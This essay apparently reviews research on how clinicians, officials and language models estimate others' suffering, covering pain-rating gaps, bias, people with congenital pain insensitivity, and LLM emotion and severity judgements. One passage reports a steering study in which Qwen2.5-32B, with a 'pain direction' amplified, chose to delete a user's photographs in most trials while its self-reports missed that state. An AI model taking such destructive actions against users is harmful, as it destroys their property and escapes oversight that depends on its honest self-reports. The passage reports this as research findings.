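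More recent work also gives some reason to think the problem is smaller than it appeared. *Prevalence of prehospital pain and pain assessment difference between patients and paramedics* (2024) found a smaller difference between ambulance crews' and patients' assessments than earlier studies had. It also raises the question of whether patients overstate their pain. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* (2022) describes patients with foot and ankle problems who reported more pain to the surgeon than to the nurse, perhaps in the hope of quicker treatment.

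Clinical experience doesn't reliably narrow the gap. Solomon (2001) linked greater clinical experience with greater underestimation in *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*. *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain* cites later studies in which expert doctors gave lower ratings than novices. But in the 2022 emergency department study, where doctors rated patients from videos, senior doctors were more likely to give high scores, especially for illnesses not directly related to pain.

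One of the studies on exposure found that people who had seen a lot of pain were about as good as others at telling apart different levels of pain in faces, but were less likely to say that someone was in pain at all. An experienced nurse could therefore correctly say which of two patients hurts more and still decide that neither needs morphine. She may have become hardened. Or she may have seen people with severe burns and now reserve the top of the pain scale for worse pain than her patients have ever known, in which case her 6 and their 8 could describe the same pain.

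Knowing the particular patient may matter more than general experience. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* (2008), nurses came within one point of the patient's own rating 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a researcher. The nurses looked after these patients and may have talked to them about their pain, so their greater accuracy could be another benefit of asking.

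### Whose pain clinicians doubt

Clinicians' errors also depend on who the patient is. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (2026), a review of 21 articles, reports that clinicians are more likely to think women exaggerate pain or that its cause is psychological, and that they treat women's pain as less urgent. Only six of the articles dealt with how clinicians assess pain, and one found that clinicians considered women credible when they reported more pain.

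Black patients' pain is also more likely to be underestimated, according to research summarised in *Racialized disparities in pain and pain care among Belgian youth* (2025). Some people, including some with medical training, still believe that Black people feel less pain than white people. In experiments that give everyone the same painful stimulus, Black participants tend to report more pain.

The empathy gap can't explain these differences by itself. A doctor who isn't in pain is equally comfortable whether her patient is a man or a woman, so her comfort would lead her to underestimate both patients' pain. In the dual judgment model, the difference arises in the second step, where she adjusts for how she thinks the patient differs from her. Letting her feel some of the pain might raise all her estimates without changing the difference between them.

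In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Liu, Chuang and Wang (2024) found that Chinese observers judged the pain of East Asians more strictly than that of Black or white people, so people don't always discount the pain of those least like them. The observers may have expected more endurance from people like themselves, as people who had survived a hardship did in the studies by Ruttan and colleagues.

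### Imagining harder

If people misjudge others because they are lazy or indifferent, encouragement ought to help. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) tested this in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, which reports five preregistered studies with 4,776 participants. They tried to persuade people that empathy is unlimited, can be developed, or is socially desirable. Earlier studies had found that such messages made people more empathetic towards members of other groups.

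In general, the messages didn't increase people's reported empathy or their donations. Telling people that empathy is limited often reduced their empathy. These were short online exercises, and longer training might work better. They also measured empathic concern, so they don't show whether people can learn to estimate suffering more accurately.

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley did measure accuracy, in 25 experiments. They asked some people to take another person's perspective and gave others no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting a partner's tastes. When they described eight of these tests to 336 people, about two-thirds expected the instruction to help. It didn't help consistently on any of them, and overall it made people slightly less accurate.

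The instruction made people rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no better. Eyal and colleagues point out that many earlier studies couldn't have detected this, because they tested only cases where two people were known to disagree. If researchers test Republicans only on questions where Democrats think the opposite, anything that makes the Republicans project less will make them more accurate. The mug experiments have the same problem, because any higher bid was a better one.

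None of the tests involved pain or hunger, and people might imagine those more accurately if they tried. But when Nordgren and colleagues told tired and rested students to correct for their own state, the students failed to do so too. Telling the official to think harder about the detainee's second night may make her more confident in her answer without making it more accurate.

### Asking

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either half the statements or all of them. A control group used whatever method they liked.

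| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.5 |
| Used any method they liked | 4.90 | 12.6 |
| Asked about half of the statements | 6.35 or 7.43, depending on which half | 13.5 or 14.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.60 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly improved accuracy, even for couples who had been together for ten years on average. That is hardly surprising, since asking reveals what someone thinks, and writing about a partner's day is an odd way to prepare for questions about his opinions. It is more surprising that those who had asked about everything were only slightly more confident than those who had imagined, though they were more than twice as accurate. Asking also helped only with the statements a couple had discussed. *Through a looking glass darkly* concludes more generally that the best way to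 learn what is in someone's mind is to ask rather than infer.

The timing of questions about suffering matters. Researchers could question volunteers while they stay awake for two nights in a sleep laboratory, much as Riis and colleagues questioned dialysis patients during their daily lives. The official would then have answers from people in the hot state who have nothing to gain by exaggerating. Those answers would still understate what a detainee goes through, because volunteers can go home.

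What people are asked also matters. People who give a pain the same rating may still treat it very differently, as they did in the experiment on payment for enduring ice water. Telling an official that volunteers rated the fortieth hour without sleep at 8 out of 10 might change little, because she may have already guessed 8. If most of them had given up $200 to go to bed, she would probably learn more from hearing that.

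### When the answer is missing or nobody believes it

Asking doesn't help when patients can't describe their pain, as with babies and many people in intensive care. CareSearch's *Barriers to Pain Management* warns that clinicians are especially likely to miss pain in the very young and the very old, because some wrongly believe that these patients don't feel it. Clinicians who believe this won't look for signs of pain either.

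Clinicians then have to rely on behaviour. The study of low back pain found that facial expressions outweighed the way patients moved when clinicians estimated their pain. Relying on behaviour may work for a baby who cries, but a patient on strong sedatives may hardly move his face, and Adam Smith's hero doesn't even groan under torture. Researchers can check a scale based on behaviour against the reports of patients who can talk, but they have to assume that it works equally well for those who can't.

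Other people can speak but play down their pain. Some patients quoted in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* gave low ratings because they thought they could bear more than most people. One did so partly from a feeling that "the doctor knows more than I do". If that doctor underestimates pain and the patient defers to her, the patient's answer will repeat her mistake. People also tend to misread silence. Van Boven and colleagues report that potential helpers underestimate how awkward it is to ask for help, so they assume that people who don't ask don't need any.

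Asking is least useful when the listener has already decided not to believe the answer. In *Black Men's Patient–Clinician Experiences* (2025), one man described "an assumption that you don't know your body", and another, who had sickle cell disease, said patients like him are stigmatised as seeking narcotics. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* (2025) describes a similar assumption that patients of colour exaggerate. *Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor* (2025) found that Black women reported slightly more pain in labour than white women but were less likely to receive medication, even after the researchers adjusted for pain scores. Some of these women may have wanted less medication. But where staff had a woman's pain score and gave her less relief than others with the same score, a lack of information wasn't the problem.

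Some doubt is reasonable, because a detainee who wants to sleep has reason to say he can't bear staying awake, whether or not that is true. But if the official judges his answer by asking herself whether two nights awake could really be so bad, she is relying on her own rested imagination, and the empathy gap returns even though she asked him. She would do better to compare his account with those of people who had no reason to lie. That comparison doesn't require her to feel anything, so in principle even someone born unable to feel pain could make it.

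## Whether a machine that has never felt pain is a worse judge

People born unable to feel pain are the nearest human equivalent to a machine that has to judge it. They have congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited disorder of the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. They rate how much things like a dentist's drill hurt much as everyone else does, which suggests that people don't judge pain only by remembering their own. But they seem to judge less well when they see an injury without seeing the victim's reaction.

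### People who have never felt pain

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked 12 of these patients to rate how much events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt other people. Their ratings didn't differ from those of people who feel pain normally. The patients were also about as likely as the comparison group to see pain in people's faces.

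The patients then watched videos of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing flat on their back and a gymnast falling from a bar (Neurocritic, 2006, *Misery and Empathy*). Viewers couldn't see the victims' faces or hear them cry out. The patients rated these accidents as less painful than the comparison group did, and their ratings varied more.

People often talk about dentists' drills, so a patient can learn that drilling hurts without ever feeling it. Few people discuss how much it hurts to fall off a gymnastics bar, so the patients had to work that out from the fall itself. But nobody asked the gymnast how much the fall hurt, so we can't be sure the patients were the ones who misjudged it.

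The patients' normal ratings of described events could also hide a difference. In the ice-water experiment, people gave similar ratings but then agreed to very different amounts of pain. Nobody asked the patients how much money someone should get for having a tooth drilled without a painkiller.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who can't feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. This is plausible, because someone who cares about others may try harder to find out what hurts them. But a correlation among 12 people is weak evidence, and a higher rating isn't always more accurate.

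Danziger and two other researchers later scanned the brains of 13 patients who can't feel pain and 13 healthy people as they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both groups showed activity in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions associated with pain. Some scientists had taken such activity as a sign that observers simulate the other person's pain with their own pain system, but the patients can't have been doing that. Among the patients, but not the healthy people, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective.

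The patients may have worked out what someone else felt by thinking about the other person's situation. Jarrett suggests they may also have drawn on grief or rejection, which activate the same two regions. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also raises the possibility that their brains developed differently because they had never felt pain. In any case, a normal brain response doesn't show that someone's estimate of another person's pain is right.

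Temporarily dulling people's own pain has had mixed effects on how they respond to other people's pain. The hypnosis study found weaker brain responses to it. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 45 people wore a fake painkilling gel on their right hand, which made that hand hurt less. They felt no less empathy for people with injured right hands than for people with injured left hands.

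The patients' results are good evidence that a judge can learn a lot about pain without having felt it, but weaker evidence about machines. The patients had felt hunger, fear and sadness, and had grown up seeing other people cry when they were hurt.

### Naming feelings and sharing them

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) reports how 11 of them did on psychological tests designed for people. In one test, the task is to identify what a person in a described situation would feel. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for psychology students. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions, it scored 14, while undergraduates averaged about 44.

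The low score is hard to interpret because the questionnaire can't distinguish a model that lacks concern from one trained to deny it. It asks people to describe their own feelings, and developers often train models to say they have none. Five of the 11 models scored exactly zero, which may only mean that they wouldn't answer as if they had feelings.

Researchers trying to measure affective empathy also disagree about what it is. Williams and Rosman define it as sharing someone's feelings. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as responding to those feelings appropriately, which a model could do without feeling anything. People often rate models' replies as highly empathetic, but it isn't known whether those replies depend on an internal representation of the user's emotions or only on patterns in how people write sympathetic messages.

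Models do less well when they have to identify the exact emotion. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They hid the emotion words, which covered 251 different emotions, and had 14 models fill them in. The models rarely chose the writer's exact word, though some often captured the more basic emotion behind it. This is a strict test, since many human readers would also write "scared" where the writer had put "afraid".

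Language models' emotional skill also varies a lot from task to task. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 480 items in English and Chinese. GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions but came last in Chinese conversations that called for empathy. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, came first in the English conversations although it was worse than GPT-5 at recognising emotions.

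All nine models had trouble identifying emotions that people hide, and none got more than 39% of them right in English. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the colleague's emotion as hurt, but the expected answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. This weakness would matter in a prison or a hospital, where people often play down what they feel. But experts wrote the items and chose the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than with anyone who had the feeling.

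### Models compared with sufferers' own reports

A better test compares a model's estimate with what the sufferer says. In Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, GPT-4 read written accounts by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain, and rated the severity of their pain and disability. The correlations between its ratings and the patients' answers to a questionnaire about how fibromyalgia affected them were between 0.43 and 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. GPT-4 also rated pain slightly higher than two human experts had, even though its instructions included a warning against inflating the scores.

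Other studies have found similar or stronger links between language and pain. *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing for chronic pain* lists one in which text predicted pain with a correlation of 0.44. *Turning Patients' Open-Ended Narratives of Chronic Pain Into Quantitative Measures* (Norel, Gewandter and colleagues, 2025) found that measures of the meaning of back-pain patients' words correlated strongly with their pain ratings, though the sample was small.

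The largest of these comparisons concerned post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the September 11 attacks on the World Trade Center and had also filled in a standard symptom questionnaire. Two human experts read 187 of the interviews and estimated the responders' questionnaire scores. Their estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual scores, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.

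The two experts agreed with each other almost perfectly, so agreement between human judges is poor evidence that they are right. But we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5 avoids the empathy gap. A judge who rated everyone's suffering three points too low would still rank people correctly, and her estimates would correlate perfectly with their reports. To detect whether a judge generally underestimates suffering, researchers have to compare the average estimate with the average report.

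Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and had each one rate 189 interviews. The interviewees had also answered a questionnaire about their symptoms. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while lasting differences between the interviewees explained only 10.5%.

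Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people about equally well but had very different thresholds for flagging depression. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive for depression based on their own answers, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

Most of this research used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The studies looked at pain and mental distress, so the results may not apply to hunger or craving.

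No published study seems to have tested whether language models show a hot-cold gap. Researchers could describe the ice-water experiment to a model and ask how many offers people would accept after feeling the water. The true average was 4.2, so an answer close to 9.9, the average for people who hadn't touched the water, would suggest that the model makes the same mistake they did. But a model may have learned the published result during training, so the researchers would need to use a new experiment.

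### No hunger of its own

A model might be a better judge than a person because it has no passing bodily state, such as being full after lunch, to project onto others. The projection formula starts from the judge's present state, so it can't apply to a model in the usual way. A model can also draw on accounts from many more sufferers than any official could interview.

But things that shouldn't matter affect models too. The models in Lin's study sometimes answered by choosing a letter from A to D. When Lin reversed the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged as depressed typically changed by 21 percentage points. This is as arbitrary as a ruling that depends on when the judge had lunch, but easier to detect because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different ways. Averaging the results helps only partly.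 Even when scores were averaged across 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats, only about half of their variation reflected real differences between people.

A model can also be in an internal state that affects its choices but doesn't show up in its reports. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in several models, which is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Researchers can artificially strengthen this pattern while the model is running. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) builds on this work.

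Ferrara altered the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. They could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional change, or no change. Qwen2.5-32B didn't choose pain in any of 2,880 trials with altered activity. The smaller models almost never chose it, and hardly more often than when they saw only the text they had written.

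The state was still there, since a simple statistical classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98% accuracy. The pain direction also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction, compared with at most 29% with a direction for sadness.

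This finding weakens the argument that a model must be neutral because it reports no feelings. A comfortable official doesn't notice how her comfort affects her judgment, and a model's reports may also miss what affects its judgment. The finding doesn't mean that the models were in pain. The direction comes from sentences about pain, and strengthening it made the models' writing self-critical without making them mention physical pain.

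One of Ferrara's control tests comes close to testing for projection. When the researchers strengthened the pain direction enough, the models started to mention pain, but about as often when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else as when describing themselves. This looks a little like a thirsty person seeing thirst in a lost hiker, but strengthening the direction may equally have made words for pain more likely on any subject. Nobody strengthens a pain direction in a model that is advising an official, so the experiment shows only that such an error is possible.

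### Nothing to compare a number with

A model might instead be a worse judge because it has never had a pain to compare other pains with. Someone who has broken a wrist has at least that pain as a reference when rating others from 1 to 10, while a model has only seen how people use the numbers.

The PTSD research offers some support for this. When Kaliosis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B no background information, its estimates were off by an average of 11.0 points. When they included the usual distribution of scores, the error fell to 7.8 points, but the model's ranking of people barely improved. Its original estimates already reflected, to some extent, who was suffering more, but they were in the wrong place on the scale.

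This problem seems fixable. Lin used the self-reported scores of 40 people as a fixed reference point for adjusting the model raters, which raised their accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved their disagreement with one another. The models still reached different decisions about one person in five.

Suffering is harder for a model to judge when there are no reports to learn from. If interrogators invented a new technique, the model would have to estimate the suffering from a physical description, much as the patients who cannot feel pain had to estimate it from silent videos. An official could at least try the technique briefly, though trying it in safe conditions might mislead her too.

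Machines can learn from evidence other than text. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used pulse recordings from more than 21,000 hospital patients to predict whether they would report pain. When a patient reported pain at one moment and no pain at another, a system that also used the patient's earlier pulse recordings gave the painful moment the higher score about 72% of the time. Without those earlier recordings, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The language model only explained the predictions.

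Such a system might eventually help with patients who can't speak. But it learned from patients who could, and pulse changes with breathing and body temperature as well as pain. The researchers still used the patients' own reports to decide whether the machine was right.

A machine's lack of concern might also make it a worse judge. Among people born unable to feel pain, those with less emotional empathy gave lower estimates of others' pain, so a judge with neither pain nor empathy might do worst. This would be a serious objection if nothing else could improve estimates the way concern does. But if concern mainly makes people look harder for signs of suffering, developers could train or instruct a model to look for those signs. Firth thought his ideal observer could do without compassion for a similar reason.

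Concern might still matter after the judge has estimated the suffering and must decide how much it counts. A model could correctly predict that a prisoner would rate his distress at 9 out of 10 and then give that rating hardly any weight. But a human judge could do this too, and a questionnaire about feelings won't show whether either of them does.

### What models learn from comfortable writers

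A model might also make much the same mistakes as people, because people wrote the text it learned from. Most people who write about hunger or exhaustion are probably neither starving nor exhausted at the time. Even sufferers usually write after they have recovered. Some of Stalin's victims gave in after being kept awake and later could no longer understand why. A model that learned from their memoirs might treat sleep deprivation as mild.

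In the earlier invented example, an hour's sleep is worth 100 units to someone who has been awake for 40 hours, but a rested person guesses 64. Suppose that rested people wrote 80% of what a model learned about sleeplessness and exhausted people wrote the other 20%. If the model averaged them, it would estimate 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 100, or about 71 units. It would still underestimate exhaustion, but by a little less than the official does. However, models don't simply average, and the official could instruct this one to rely only on what people said while they were awake in the night.

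There is some evidence that models reproduce human biases about suffering. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025), models played the part of someone from a particular race, nationality or religion and estimated how strongly another person had felt an emotion. They gave higher estimates when the other person belonged to the same group. But an official could avoid asking the model to play a part.

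Language models don't always show other human biases. Clinicians tend to underestimate Black patients' pain, and an earlier study found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on a patient's race and gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 later models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They gave the models the same cases but changed the patient's race and sex, sometimes indicating these only by a name. They found no reliable bias against any group, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point out of 10. They were less certain about bias in decisions to prescribe opioids.

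The models differed much more from one another. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the higher dose of opioids in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that checked its model only for racial bias could miss this much larger problem.

So far, models seem to overestimate suffering more often than they underestimate it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply inherited the cold-to-hot gap. GPT-4 rated fibromyalgia slightly higher than the experts did. Lv and colleagues found that most models exaggerated the severity of psychological crises, for example by treating a user who was stressed at work but looking forward to a holiday as at higher risk. In a second set of interviews, Lin found that among raters that ranked people reasonably well, the typical one flagged 51% of people as depressed, while 34% screened positive on their own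 answers.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but it isn't conclusive. These studies mostly involved people describing their own distress, and a model may react strongly to words such as "hopeless". It could still underestimate a state that people rarely put into words, such as the second night without sleep. Developers may also train models to be cautious about anyone who might be at risk, which would hide an underestimate that came from the original training text.

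### A ruling on solitary confinement

Suppose a tribunal must decide whether 60 days of solitary confinement would cause a prisoner severe suffering. It could appoint a calm judge, a judge who is in distress, or a language model that has read statements by prisoners.

The calm judge has a busy job and a large family, so when she imagines being alone, she may think of a quiet weekend and underestimate how hard isolation is. She could also make the opposite mistake, as the blindfolded students seem to have done, by imagining a prisoner's frightening first night and assuming that all 60 nights are like it. We can't tell which mistake she will make, because we don't know whether prisoners get used to being alone or find it harder as the weeks go by.

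The judge in distress has recently lost her husband and is very lonely. In the torture studies, people who felt left out were more likely to call solitary confinement torture, so she will probably judge it more severely than her colleague will. She may understand the prisoner better, or she may be projecting her own grief onto him. If he has spent months in fear of other inmates, he might be relieved to have a cell to himself.

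The effect of physical pain on her judgment would be harder to predict. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found less empathic concern and perspective-taking among people with spinal injuries, and linked this to their chronic pain. However, *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation* cites evidence that people with persistent pain generally show more empathy for others in pain.

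The model doesn't have to imagine the cell, but its judgment depends on who wrote the statements. Prisoners suing the prison have a reason to exaggerate. Those who have deteriorated most may not write at all, and those who write years later may have forgotten how bad it was. A man who writes that he is fine and keeps himself busy may be hiding despair, which models are poor at recognising. The model could also just repeat any ratings it finds in the statements.

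To find out who is right, researchers could ask randomly chosen prisoners how they feel at random times during their confinement, as Riis and colleagues did with dialysis patients. They could ask prisoners in ordinary cells the same questions. They would have to keep the answers from the guards, or prisoners might say whatever they thought would get them out.

Since people can mean different things by the same rating, the researchers could also ask prisoners how many extra days they would serve in an ordinary cell to avoid one more day alone. Suppose the average answer is three days. If the calm judge guesses one and the lonely judge guesses six, the calm judge has underestimated how much prisoners want to avoid isolation and the lonely judge has overestimated it.

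The tribunal could learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, it could ask the lonely judge again a year later, when her grief has eased. If she then guesses three, her own state probably explains her first answer. It could also compare the calm judge's guesses for the second and fiftieth days with what prisoners said on those days, to see whether she had imagined only the beginning.

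The tribunal could test the model by removing the prisoners' ratings from their statements and seeing how well it predicted those ratings. It could then attach false ratings to the same statements. If the model's estimates followed the false ratings, it would be copying. The tribunal should also try a second model and a different wording. It should add some unlabelled statements from prisoners in ordinary cells to check that the model doesn't find severe suffering everywhere. If the model's estimates were consistently too high or too low, the answers of a few dozen prisoners might be enough to correct them.

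Even the prisoners' own valuation of time in isolation is open to question. A man on his fortieth day alone might agree to ten extra days in an ordinary cell in exchange for one day of company, then regret it a month after his release. He may have been desperate when he agreed, or he may have forgotten how bad isolation was by the time he regretted it. The tribunal would have to decide how much weight to give each judgment, and it could not settle that by measuring anyone's accuracy.

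A test could still check whether a judge gives suffering any weight at all by presenting the same case twice. In one version, the prisoners say they would serve two extra days to avoid a day in solitary confinement, and in the other they say they would serve 20. A judge, human or machine, who gave the same ruling for the same reasons both times would probably be ignoring what the prisoners had said.
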